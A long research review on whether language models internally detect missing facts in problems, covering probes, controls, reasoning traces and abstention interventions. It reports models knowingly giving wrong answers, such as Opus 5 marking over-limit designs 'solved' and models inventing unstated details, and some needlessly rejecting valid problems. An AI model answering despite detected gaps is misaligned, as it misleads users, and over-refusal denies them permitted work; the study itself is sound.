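In 10 of its 21 mistaken acceptances, Opus 5 wrote that the design exceeded the limit but still gave the status "solved". In another 5, it gave a limit below the stated load or speed without comment. So in at least these 15 cases, it calculated the limit but didn't reject the design. Newer models mostly don't have this problem. In the same study, when Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol gave full answers, they rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 valid ones.

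A comparable test for missing facts would ask a model for the number of adult tickets in one conversation and, in another, whether the facts determine that number. It would also need complete problems, including some with only an irrelevant fact removed. A model that failed the first task but passed the second can check for missing facts, but might do so only when asked.

### What a wrong answer leaves open

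Suppose a model detects the gap in a fraction d of underdetermined problems and declines to answer a fraction r of those. If it never declines without detecting a gap, its abstention rate is d × r. A rate of 20% could come from a model that detects one gap in five and always declines when it does, or from a model that detects every gap and declines one time in five. We can therefore estimate d × r from the replies, but not d and r separately.

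Gu and colleagues tried to estimate the two separately by having a language model read the written reasoning. Before any extra training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the missing information in 52.9% of cases and abstained in 40.0% of those, which gives the 21.1% in the table above. But the 52.9% includes only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that recognition. Its hidden states might also represent missing information that the reasoning never mentions, in which case the true d would be higher.

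The split between d and r matters because each calls for a different remedy. A model that doesn't detect gaps needs a better way to find them, while one that detects them and answers anyway needs different incentives, and sometimes a change of prompt is enough. Yang and Wang told models that a correct answer would score 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9 and "cannot solve" would score 0, so answering had a positive expected score only above 90% confidence. Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, with no false alarms. But the same prompt led Claude Haiku 5.5 to reject 16 of 20 valid beams, so it can also make a model reject problems indiscriminately.

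Answering can also have a more benign explanation. A model might detect that information is missing, infer that the user wants a rough figure, and answer using an unstated assumption.

A model that declines to answer hasn't necessarily noticed that information is missing. In Yang and Wang's test of 30 problem pairs, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 valid ones, and the only reason it gave each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a similar result for eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised a model's rate by at most about 11 percentage points, so the rates mostly reflected how cautious each model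 was in general.

Even when a model's reply names the right missing fact, the reply doesn't show whether the model detected the gap while reading the problem or only after trying to solve it.

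## Reading the model's state before it writes anything

A probe that reads the last prompt token can't be picking up the model's written working, because the model hasn't written any yet. It is harder to establish that the model has worked out that a fact is missing, because other things could produce the same score.

### Fitting the probe

Kamiński and colleagues use a fairly standard procedure:

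1. For each prompt, save the hidden state at the last prompt token in every layer.
2. Choose a layer, divide the problems into five equal parts, and set one part aside.
3. Rescale each number in the hidden states to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using averages from the other four parts only.
4. Fit a regularized logistic regression to those four parts and score it on the fifth.
5. Repeat until every part has served as the test set, then average the scores.

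For a hidden state h, logistic regression computes z = w·h + b and turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The vector w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is 1 for an underdetermined problem and 0 for a solvable one. The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second penalises large weights, and it matters because a hidden state usually contains thousands of numbers, while Kamiński and colleagues have at most 600 problems per dataset. With more weights than problems, a linear classifier can usually fit the training labels perfectly even if someone assigned them at random, so only the score on unseen problems is informative.

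*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) uses a simpler method called difference of means. The method subtracts the average hidden state of answerable questions from that of unanswerable ones to get a vector v. A new question with hidden state h gets the score h·v/‖v‖, which measures how far h lies along v, and the question counts as unanswerable if its score is above a chosen threshold.

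The two methods can disagree. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. A missing fact raises the first by 2, and a long problem raises both by 4.

| Problem | Hidden state | Difference-of-means score | z with w = (2, −2), b = −2 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, solvable | (1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Short, underdetermined | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Long, solvable | (5, 5) | 5 | −2 | 0.12 |
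| Long, underdetermined | (7, 5) | 7 | 2 | 0.88 |

The class averages are (5, 3) and (3, 3), so v is (2, 0) and the score depends only on the first number. The long solvable problem then scores higher than the short underdetermined one, so one of the four pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression can use weights like those in the table, which cancel the length and separate the classes perfectly.

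The same flexibility lets logistic regression fit chance patterns in the training set. Increasing λ limits this. If the two classes are the same size, the fitted direction approaches the difference between the class means as λ grows.

### Questions about a supplied passage

This line of research began with Slobodkin and colleagues, who tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on three sets of questions about passages. They trained each probe on the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. When the prompt gave no hint that a question might be unanswerable, the models' replies identified unanswerable questions with F1 scores of 6 to 46. The probes scored between 75.5 and 90.4.

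They then added a hint to the prompt. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the hint raised the F1 score of Flan-UL2's replies from 13.8 to 83.9, while the probe's score hardly changed, from 87.3 to 87.9, so the probe lost most of its advantage. The hint evidently changed the model's replies much more than the information a probe could read from its hidden state. On SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Flan-UL2's replies scored 92.3 with the hint, slightly better than the probe's 89.9.

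For comparison, Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on the first layer, and these scored only 15 to 48. This is a weak baseline because a token's vector in the first layer reflects only the token itself, so the probes had no information about the passage or the question. Their low scores don't show how well a classifier could do from the wording of the whole prompt.

Lavi and colleagues measured slightly earlier, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. They prompted the model to write "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each method detected for Llama 3 8B, with each probe trained and tested on the same dataset.

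| Dataset | Model's own reply | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 57.3% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| RepLiQA | 41.9% | 97.7% | 96.1% |
| Natural Questions | 63.7% | 83.6% | 80.0% |
| MuSiQue | 89.1% | 85.6% | 77.8% |

On three of the four datasets, both probes flagged many unanswerable questions that the model went on to answer. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the model's own replies flagged more unanswerable questions than either probe did. These percentages do not account for false alarms. Lavi and colleagues also report F1 scores that weight answerable and unanswerable questions equally. On Llama 3, the average is 86.5 for logistic regression and 83.7 for difference of means. On Gemma 3 12B, the averages are 87.8 and 82.4.

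The direction could reflect a readiness to abstain as much as a judgement about the passage. Every prompt offered the word "unanswerable", and the researchers chose the layer and token position where adding the direction most increased the model's tendency to write that word.

Some of the errors come from the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 questions that the difference-of-means method had misclassified and judged that the official label was wrong in 26. Another 12 had an answer in the passage that wasn't clearly connected to the question. They attributed 53 errors to the direction itself.

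### Sparse features

A probe trained on labels will find any pattern that separates them, whether or not the model treats that pattern as a unit. Sparse autoencoders partly address this problem because they are trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few features out of a very large set. If one of those features responded to unanswerable questions, that would be somewhat better evidence of a concept that the model itself uses.

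Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched about 131,000 such features in each of two layers of Gemma 2. Using 2,000 SQuAD questions, they picked the single features that best predicted answerability and compared them with linear probes trained on the same questions. On other SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80% accurate and the probes about 90%. The probes had an advantage here because all their weights were trained for the task, whereas a single feature is fixed beforehand.

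Outside SQuAD, the results were uneven for both methods. One new test is very close to a missing-fact problem. It gives values such as n = 17 and u = 38 and then asks for n × t. In layer 31, the probe and several features did well on it, but performance was considerably worse in layer 20. The probe did badly on questions that required knowing a celebrity's age, although a few features did well. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions about passages.

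Combining features helped on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues looked directly for features that worked on those datasets, they found some in layer 20, but these were different from the ones the SQuAD search had selected. The model may therefore have different features for different kinds of unanswerable question, and a search based on one kind can miss the others.

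### Maths problems with a missing fact

Kamiński and colleagues tested six recent open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Their main comparison uses SUM and UMWP, the two sets of edited maths problems, along with SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware. Each model's average AUROC over the four datasets was between 0.94 and 0.98.

Probes score about 0.995 on SelfAware, which raises those averages, but SelfAware isn't about missing facts. Without it, the averages fall to about 0.92 to 0.97, which is still high. To check a previous result, Kamiński and colleagues also tested an older reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For that model, the scores were 0.948 on UMWP and 0.871 on SUM. Both datasets also include faults other than missing facts, so these scores don't measure only the detection of underdetermined problems.

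Wang, Singh and Wang at Johns Hopkins University studied missing information more directly. Their paper, *When LLMs Know They Don't*, reports that linear probes detected "logically insufficient" maths questions with F1 scores of 80% to 91% across four models and three benchmarks, while the models' own verdicts were close to chance, with an average gap of 25.6 percentage points. If both figures use the same measure, the models' verdicts must have averaged between 54% and 65%. An F1 score of 80% is less impressive than it may look, because a classifier that called every question insufficient would score 67% on a balanced set.

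The project's public page has a summary and a poster but lists the paper as "Coming Soon". The page gives no results for individual models or benchmarks and describes no controls. The main evidence for its claim that models already "know" when they lack information is therefore the headline scores, and a high score can have several other explanations.

### Shuffled labels, word counts and random weights

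The probe may simply have fitted noise. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that linear probes can do well even on random control tasks, because hidden states have so many dimensions. The usual check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. If the probe still beats guessing on unseen problems, something is wrong with the test. Kamiński and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 with shuffled labels, about the same as guessing, so their scores with the real labels don't come from chance or from picking a layer that happened to score well.

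However, shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe relies on clues in the wording, because it breaks the link between the labels and the wording too. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy. A shuffled-label test put the odds of doing so by chance below 1 in 5,000, but differences in task format explained all of the accuracy.

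A text-only baseline can check for this. Kamiński and colleagues ran the word-count classifier that scored 0.94 on SelfAware on the same training and test problems as their probes. It also scored 0.94 on KUQ, but only 0.24 on SUM's minimal pairs and 0.48 on MuSiQue, where each question appears with both a sufficient and an insufficient passage. Across the maths and passage datasets, the probes beat word counts by 0.44 to 0.72.

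A score of 0.24 is much worse than guessing, probably because of how the researchers split the pairs between the training and test sets. Suppose the complete ticket problem is in the training set, labelled solvable, and the version without the takings is in the test set. The two share nearly all their words, so a classifier based on word counts will tend to label the second one solvable too. With many such pairs, it would systematically rank problems in the wrong order.

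The 0.24 therefore doesn't show that SUM's wording contains no clues. A fairer baseline would keep both versions of a problem together and also count numbers and sentences. But splitting the pairs should also mislead a probe that relies on wording, so the high probe scores on SUM are hard to explain by shared vocabulary.

To remove the effect of vocabulary, Kamiński and colleagues also predicted each hidden state from the word counts, subtracted the prediction, and trained probes on what was left. On SelfAware, these probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92. Something beyond individual words must separate the two classes there, but it could be the style or subject of the questions, which word counts only partly capture.

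A third control uses a model with the same architecture but random weights. This model has learned nothing, but it still mixes information from different parts of the input, and a linear probe can use that mixture. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, applied this control to something close to underdetermination. They gave eight language models engineering drawings in text form and trained probes to predict whether each drawing had too few constraints, the right number or too many.

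| Classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.33 |
| Number of shapes only | 0.42 |
| Probe on models with random weights | 0.68–0.69 |
| Decision trees on the raw measurements | about 0.70 |
| Probe on trained models | 0.72–0.74 |

Training added only 0.04 to 0.05 to the probes' scores. Most of the score in the last row therefore requires no learning by the model, so that row alone is weak evidence that language models learn to recognise underconstrained drawings.

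The task only partly resembles word problems, though. The text listed the shapes and their measurements but left out the constraints, so a classifier had to infer from the geometry what the designer had probably specified. The labels also come from counting degrees of freedom rather than from the rank of the equations, so a redundant constraint could make them wrong. Even so, the random-weight control would be worth adding to the tests on SUM and UMWP.

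### When the probe does the working

A probe might also compute a property that the model never computes. To solve the ticket problem, a model has to keep track of which facts it has read. If one number in the hidden state records whether the text gives the takings, a probe trained on ticket problems could detect the missing fact perfectly just by putting a negative weight on that number, even if the model never connected the takings with the question.

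Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) faced this problem in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, a study of three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B. They chose sums so that the model got about half of them right, and read its hidden state at the equals sign. In the last few layers, probes predicted the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. Either the hidden state contained the correct digit even when the model's reply was wrong, or the probes computed the digit from the two numbers being added.

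To test whether the probes for the sum were doing the addition themselves, the researchers trained other probes on layer 5 to read the operands, the numbers being added. These probes recovered each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the sum probes became accurate only in much deeper layers. If the sum probes had been doing the addition, they should have been accurate as soon as the operands were available.

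Sun, Stolfo and Sachan think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result, and they don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer. The control also doesn't rule out the possibility that deeper layers store the operands in a form that is easier for a probe to add.

Researchers could run a similar test for missing facts. They would find the layer where a probe can identify which quantities the problem gives and which one it asks for, then check whether underdetermination becomes detectable only in a later layer.

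The choice of problems can also prevent a linear probe from working out for itself whether a problem is underdetermined. Suppose every problem in a set is about a theatre and leaves out either the number of seats in the balcony or the number of benches in the foyer. Each question is about either the stalls, which depend on the balcony, or the bar, which depends on the foyer.

| Missing fact | Question about the stalls | Question about the bar |
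|---|---|---|
| Seats in the balcony | Underdetermined | Solvable |
| Benches in the foyer | Solvable | Underdetermined |

With equal numbers of each kind of problem, neither the missing fact nor the question predicts the label alone. A linear probe given one number for the missing fact and one for the question would score an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever its weights, because the label depends on whether the two match. A high score would mean that the model's layers had already combined them. The random-weight control would still be necessary, since even an untrained network might combine them by chance.

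A probe could also be detecting how likely the model is to answer correctly. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a direction in the model's activations, visible just after it reads a question, that separates questions it will answer correctly from those it will get wrong. No specific number can be a correct answer to an underdetermined problem, so a probe that detects likely failure might appear to detect missing facts. The paper presents this direction as one for factual correctness and treats reasoning as distinct, so it may not explain results in maths. Running the probe on solvable problems that the model gets wrong would test this, because a detector of missing facts should give them low scores.

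### What the output probabilities already contain

Even if a probe detects something that the model computed, the model's logits, the scores behind its next-token probabilities, may already separate the two kinds of problem without a probe. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested this on logic problems. They gave Qwen3-0.6B premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had a single change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time.

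The model's replies didn't distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, but a probe did, with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures that weren't in its training data. The margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, requires no training and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.887.

The margin is a kind of linear probe. It equals u·h, where h is the model's final hidden state and u is a vector fixed by the model's output weights. When restricted to the two words, the model outputs YES if the margin is above zero. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one a margin of 2. The model outputs YES for both, with probabilities of 98% and 88%, even though the valid conclusion has the larger margin. Raising the threshold from 0 to 3 would make both answers correct. For Qwen3-0.6B, a threshold of about 2.9, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from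 50% to 81%.

Larger models left even less for the probe to add.

| Model | Accuracy of written replies | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse replies than the smaller model, largely because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO, but its margin was just as informative.

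Part of the signal came from the conclusions alone. For the smallest model, a probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, since an altered sentence can look implausible by itself. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so there it must have used information the model had computed from the premises.

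The probe had a clearer advantage when the model could only partly do the task. Villuri and colleagues described a series of moves on a grid and asked whether a stated final position was right. With two or three moves, the smallest model's margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. With four to six moves, both were near chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. A probe can find information that barely affects the output, but this one found little when the model had apparently failed to track the path.

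Some of the evidence on unanswerable questions fits the same explanation. Slobodkin and colleagues had Flan-UL2 keep its three most probable replies to each SQuAD question. Counting a question as recognised if any of the three said it was unanswerable raised the F1 score from 50.1 to 65.4, so the correct response was often ranked just below the one the model gave. The hints greatly improved the model's replies but barely changed the probe's score, so they may have worked largely by lowering the threshold for abstaining. Four worked examples had that effect on Qwen3-0.6B. They shifted the margins so that about half fell on each side of zero, and mostly preserved their order.

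Comparisons between probes and written replies, like those by Lavi and colleagues and the Johns Hopkins group, can't distinguish information hidden inside the model from a badly placed threshold for reporting it. For the ticket problem, a better comparison would ask the model whether the facts determine the number of adult tickets and measure the margin between its scores for "yes" and "no". But asking that question prompts the model to look for a gap, while a probe can be used on the original problem without that hint.

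If the prompt asks only for the number of adult tickets, there is no single pair of words to compare, because an abstention could begin in many ways. Researchers could instead sample many short replies to each problem and count how many mention a missing fact. If those counts ranked the problems as well as the probe did, the probe would have found no information beyond what was in the model's outputs. Reasoning models would need a different test, because they write pages of working before they reply.

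## What happens to the signal during reasoning

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens between the end of the prompt and its answer. If it has already detected that a fact is missing when it starts writing, something that happens during the reasoning must explain why it so often answers anyway.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu and colleagues tracked the written reasoning of five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They mainly used problems from SUM, some of which have faults other than missing facts. They prompted the models not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information or was unsolvable. Each model could write up to 10,000 tokens.

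In some runs, the model abstained. In others, it invented a detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and gave an answer. In the rest, it used up all its tokens without reaching an answer, which the researchers call cognitive fixation. One model kept returning to an operation, ⊗, that appeared in the problem without a definition.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
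| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

The table covers the 284 unanswerable problems in SUM's test set. The first three models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. All five models hit the token limit more often than they invented an answer, and some of the runs that were cut off might have ended in an abstention with a higher limit. On the easier school problems in UMWP, at most 16% of runs hit the limit, and most failures were invented answers.

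### Stopping a run partway

Liu and colleagues went back to the failed runs, stopped them partway, and made the model answer immediately. They stopped the unfinished runs wherever the model had written "wait", and the runs with invented answers at paragraph breaks. At these stops, the model could correctly abstain in more than half of the unfinished runs and in a notable share of the runs with invented answers. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, it explained correctly in a high percentage of both groups. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the flaw but fail to act on it.

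The explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the request for them tells the model that the problem has a flaw. A model that hadn't detected the flaw earlier could start searching for it after the request. Asking the same question about solvable problems would show how often the models make up a flaw when asked for one.

In failed runs, the model also produced "I don't know" at fewer stops than in successful ones, and assigned those words lower probabilities. It may therefore have recognised the flaw only weakly or intermittently in these runs, rather than firmly recognising it and ignoring it.

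### When models first express doubt

Fan and colleagues measured how soon reasoning models first write that something may be missing. They split each response to the altered GSM8K problems into paragraphs and had GPT-4o judge whether each paragraph expressed such a doubt.

| Model | Responses with a doubt | Average paragraph of first doubt | Paragraphs, altered problems | Paragraphs, complete problems |
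|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 2.0 | 54 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's output | 83.3% | 3.9 | 55 | 13 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.6% | 1.8 | 98 | 39 |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 1.6 | 80 | 29 |

The researchers found GPT-4o's verdicts "not very stable", so they ran the procedure three times. Occasional errors could account for much of the first column. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 5% of paragraphs at random, about 94% of 54-paragraph responses would contain at least one false doubt. But the first false doubt would appear around paragraph 16 on average, not paragraph 2, so the early position is better evidence than the high rates. A count for complete problems would still help, since the models may also begin complete problems by wondering whether they have enough information.

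By the second paragraph, a model has usually done little more than restate the problem. In the first paragraph of its response about Kyle's $19.50 book, R1 writes that the problem doesn't mention a discount, and the second paragraph raises the question of how to calculate the original price without one. The doubt comes from checking which facts are given, before any calculation has failed. But these problems originally had only two or three numerical conditions, so the missing information is always closely connected to the quantity the model must find. In a competition problem, a model might need to attempt a solution before detecting that information is missing.

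R1 then returns to solving the problem. Its reasoning covers sales tax, the possibility that the question is incomplete, and whether last year's best-sellers usually sell at 25% off. It eventually gives an answer based on its own assumption. Across the altered problems, R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response, compared with 4 times for complete problems. Asked for the value of γ + Ξ, s1.1 tried counting the letters in "gamma" and using the positions of γ and Ξ in the Greek alphabet. It then answered 63 by adding their values as Greek numerals, 3 and 60.

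*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* describes the same pattern in a newer group of models. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop reasoning as soon as they noticed a gap. A language model labelled each sentence of their reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 against one researcher's hand labels. Within about the first quarter of their reasoning, the models wrote that information was missing, but they carried on despite the instruction to stop.

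### Why a probe improves as the model writes

To track the internal signal, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems. For each problem, they sampled 1,000 tokens from the reasoning and gave the probes the attention output at each one. To classify a new problem partway through a run, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose steadily during the run and ended above 80% for most of the models.

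The rise in the probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model discovers the fault by trying to solve the problem, because averaging scores over more tokens would raise accuracy even if every token carried the same amount of information. Suppose the probe's score for a single token averages 0 for answerable problems and 1 for unanswerable ones, with random error of standard deviation 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe is right 69% of the time from one token, 84% from the average of four independent tokens, and 93% from the average of nine. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Early accuracy may also be low because the probe was trained on tokens from throughout the reasoning and fits the first few poorly.

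Comparing these results with those from a probe that reads only the prompt is a better way to judge what the written reasoning adds. Kamiński and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at the last prompt token, and Liu and colleagues tested the same model on its complete reasoning.

| Dataset | AUROC, prompt only | AUROC, complete reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SUM | 0.871 | 0.912 |
| UMWP | 0.948 | 0.926 |

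Most of the information these probes use is therefore available before the model writes anything. The comparison is approximate because the studies used different internal vectors and test problems. On UMWP, the comparison also favours the prompt-only probe, because it was trained on that dataset and the other probe was trained only on SUM.

The small gain on SUM could come from doubts that the model has already written down. These often appear within the first few paragraphs, so a probe that averages over the complete reasoning will usually include many tokens written after the first doubt.

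*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a control for this in a study of predicting whether a model's solution will be correct. Like the text-only baseline for prompts, it compares a classifier trained on text with one trained on hidden states, in this case using the first step of the solution. The hidden state at that step gave an AUROC of 0.787, 98% of the score for the complete reasoning.

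The signal developed differently even in closely related models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between correct and incorrect solutions was largest at the first step, but in Qwen2.5-7B it grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the model wrote.

For problems with missing facts, researchers could cut each response just before the first written doubt and compare a probe with a text classifier at that point. A language model would be a fairer text classifier than one based on word counts, which might miss an unusually phrased doubt.

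### Separate probes for solvability and the verdict

A model's hidden states might indicate that a problem is unsolvable, that the model will call it unsolvable, or both. Xiros and colleagues tried to separate these by training two probes on seven models' responses to the ReliableMath problems. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, using the dataset's labels. The "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model treated it as solvable in its response, using labels from a language model that agreed closely with two human annotators.

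The table gives each probe's AUROC and the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Model | Solvability probe | Verdict probe | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 0.504 |
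| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 |

For the reasoning models (the two Thinking models and the R1 distillation), these scores come from the final reply, after the chain of thought. Xiros and colleagues also tracked both probes through the chain of thought. The solvability probe was better than chance from the start and stayed roughly level, while the verdict probe started lower, rose steadily and overtook it. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed this pattern, although probe accuracy on the same model rose steadily in the study by Liu and colleagues. Much of the difference may arise because Xiros and colleagues scored each stretch of text separately instead of averaging over everything written up to that point, though the datasets and layers also differed.

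One modified prompt offered "unsolvable" as a possible answer, and a stronger one added that the problem was very likely to be unsolvable. With these prompts, the models abstained more often on unsolvable problems but rarely on solvable ones. Under the stronger prompt, the verdict probe alone changed its classification on 27% to 55% of unsolvable problems, depending on the model. The solvability probe alone changed on 8% to 13%, and both changed on 7% to 20%. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception under the milder prompt, where each probe changed alone about equally often.

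Xiros and colleagues conclude that invented answers mainly reflect a change in what the model expresses, and that the model still largely represents the problem as unsolvable. As further evidence, they report that the verdict probe's scores differed more between invented answers and abstentions than the solvability probe's scores did.

### Whether the model knew

The solvability probe's labels come from the dataset, so a problem whose contradiction takes olympiad-level skill to find is labelled "unsolvable" whether or not the model found it. The probe's lower scores may therefore mean that the models often didn't recognise the fault in harder problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of 0.655 means that the probe ranks a random solvable problem and a random unsolvable one in the wrong order about a third of the time. Many of that model's invented answers could come from not noticing the fault.

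In one of the paper's examples, Llama is asked how many licence plates have two different letters and two different digits if the letters must also be the same. These conditions contradict each other, but Llama answers 1,170. The solvability probe gives a score of 0.72, or a 67% probability that the problem is unsolvable, and Xiros and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognised the fault. But 81% of the probe's training data came from unsolvable problems, so a probe that had learned nothing would give a probability of about 81%. Unless the training gave extra weight to the solvable problems, the probe rated this problem as less likely to be unsolvable than average.

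The same imbalance may explain part of the prompting result. A solvability probe trained on these data will tend to classify unsolvable problems correctly already, so a hint that a problem is unsolvable can change few of its classifications. The verdict probe starts on the "solvable" side whenever the model invents an answer, so the hint can change many more. Even so, the solvability probe's classification changed on 15% to 30% of problems, including those where the verdict probe's changed too. The problems were the same, so either the hint altered what the model recognised or the probe measures something other than knowledge.

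The labels also partly explain the difference between invented answers and abstentions. On unsolvable problems, both kinds of response have the same solvability label but opposite verdict labels. Training therefore pushes the solvability probe toward the same output for both and the verdict probe toward different outputs.

The verdict probe may also just be detecting what the model has already written. Its data come from throughout the response, including tokens that follow a statement such as "there is not enough information". This would explain why the probe improves as the response goes on, even if the model has no separate mechanism for expressing a verdict.

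A low cosine doesn't establish separate mechanisms either, because noise alone can lower it. Suppose two probes each consist of the same true direction plus an error of the same length as that direction. If the errors are at right angles to the true direction and to each other, the cosine between the probes is 0.5. The two models with the lowest cosines in the table also have the weakest solvability probes, as one would expect if noise mattered. Training the solvability probe twice, on different halves of the problems, would show how high a cosine to expect when both probes are trained to detect the same thing.

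Researchers could test the theory more directly by using only responses that treat the problem as solvable. If a probe could still distinguish unsolvable problems from solvable ones, the model would have had information about the fault that its answers didn't express. The two sets of problems would have to be equally difficult, or the probe might be detecting difficulty.

Training results suggest that detection and expression can both improve. After Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model recognised missing information more often in its written reasoning and abstained more often. The trained model recognised the gap in 77.8% of underspecified questions and abstained on 63.6%. If it abstained only when it had recognised a gap, it still answered about 18% of the questions in which it had recognised one.

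### Intervening during the reasoning

Liu and colleagues used their probe to decide when to interrupt a model. After each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If this probability exceeds a threshold (0.6 for SUM), the method adds an instruction that information may be missing, that the model should not make assumptions, and that it should stop and output "I don't know" if any step depends on an unspecified value. The method also allows the model to stop reasoning early.

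Each cell in the table gives the figure for the unmodified model first, then the figure with the method. The middle column gives the share of all unanswerable problems for which the model gave a correct reason.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems | Gave the correct reason | Solved answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 14.4% → 53.2% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
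| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 19.4% → 61.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 33.5% → 62.7% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 41.9% → 64.4% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 48.2% → 69.0% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The reasons matter because a model could abstain just to obey the instruction. With the method, the number of correct reasons was 84% to 88% of the number of abstentions, slightly less than the 85% to 92% without it. So the models could usually identify the fault once the instruction prompted them to look, though they may not have identified it beforehand.

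The instruction did more than the early exit. With the early exit alone, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 26.1% of the unanswerable problems, and its share of invented answers was 33.4%, up from 27.8% with no intervention. Stopping early kept some runs from using up their tokens, but some of those runs may have ended in an invented answer instead.

The researchers also tried triggering the instruction whenever the model replied "I don't know" at a forced stop. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on SUM, this raised abstention to only 41.6%, compared with 73.9% for the probe. For Qwen3-14B, the gap was much smaller (74.3% against 78.2%). On UMWP, Qwen3-8B abstained more often with forced stops than with the probe (91.3% against 87.3%) but solved fewer answerable problems. The probe's advantage therefore depends on how readily the model expresses uncertainty when prompted. Adding the instruction at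 random points would show how much of the improvement depends on timing.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* uses training to get models to stop once they have noticed the gap. If a response has n sentences of reasoning and sentence k is the first to say that information is missing, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

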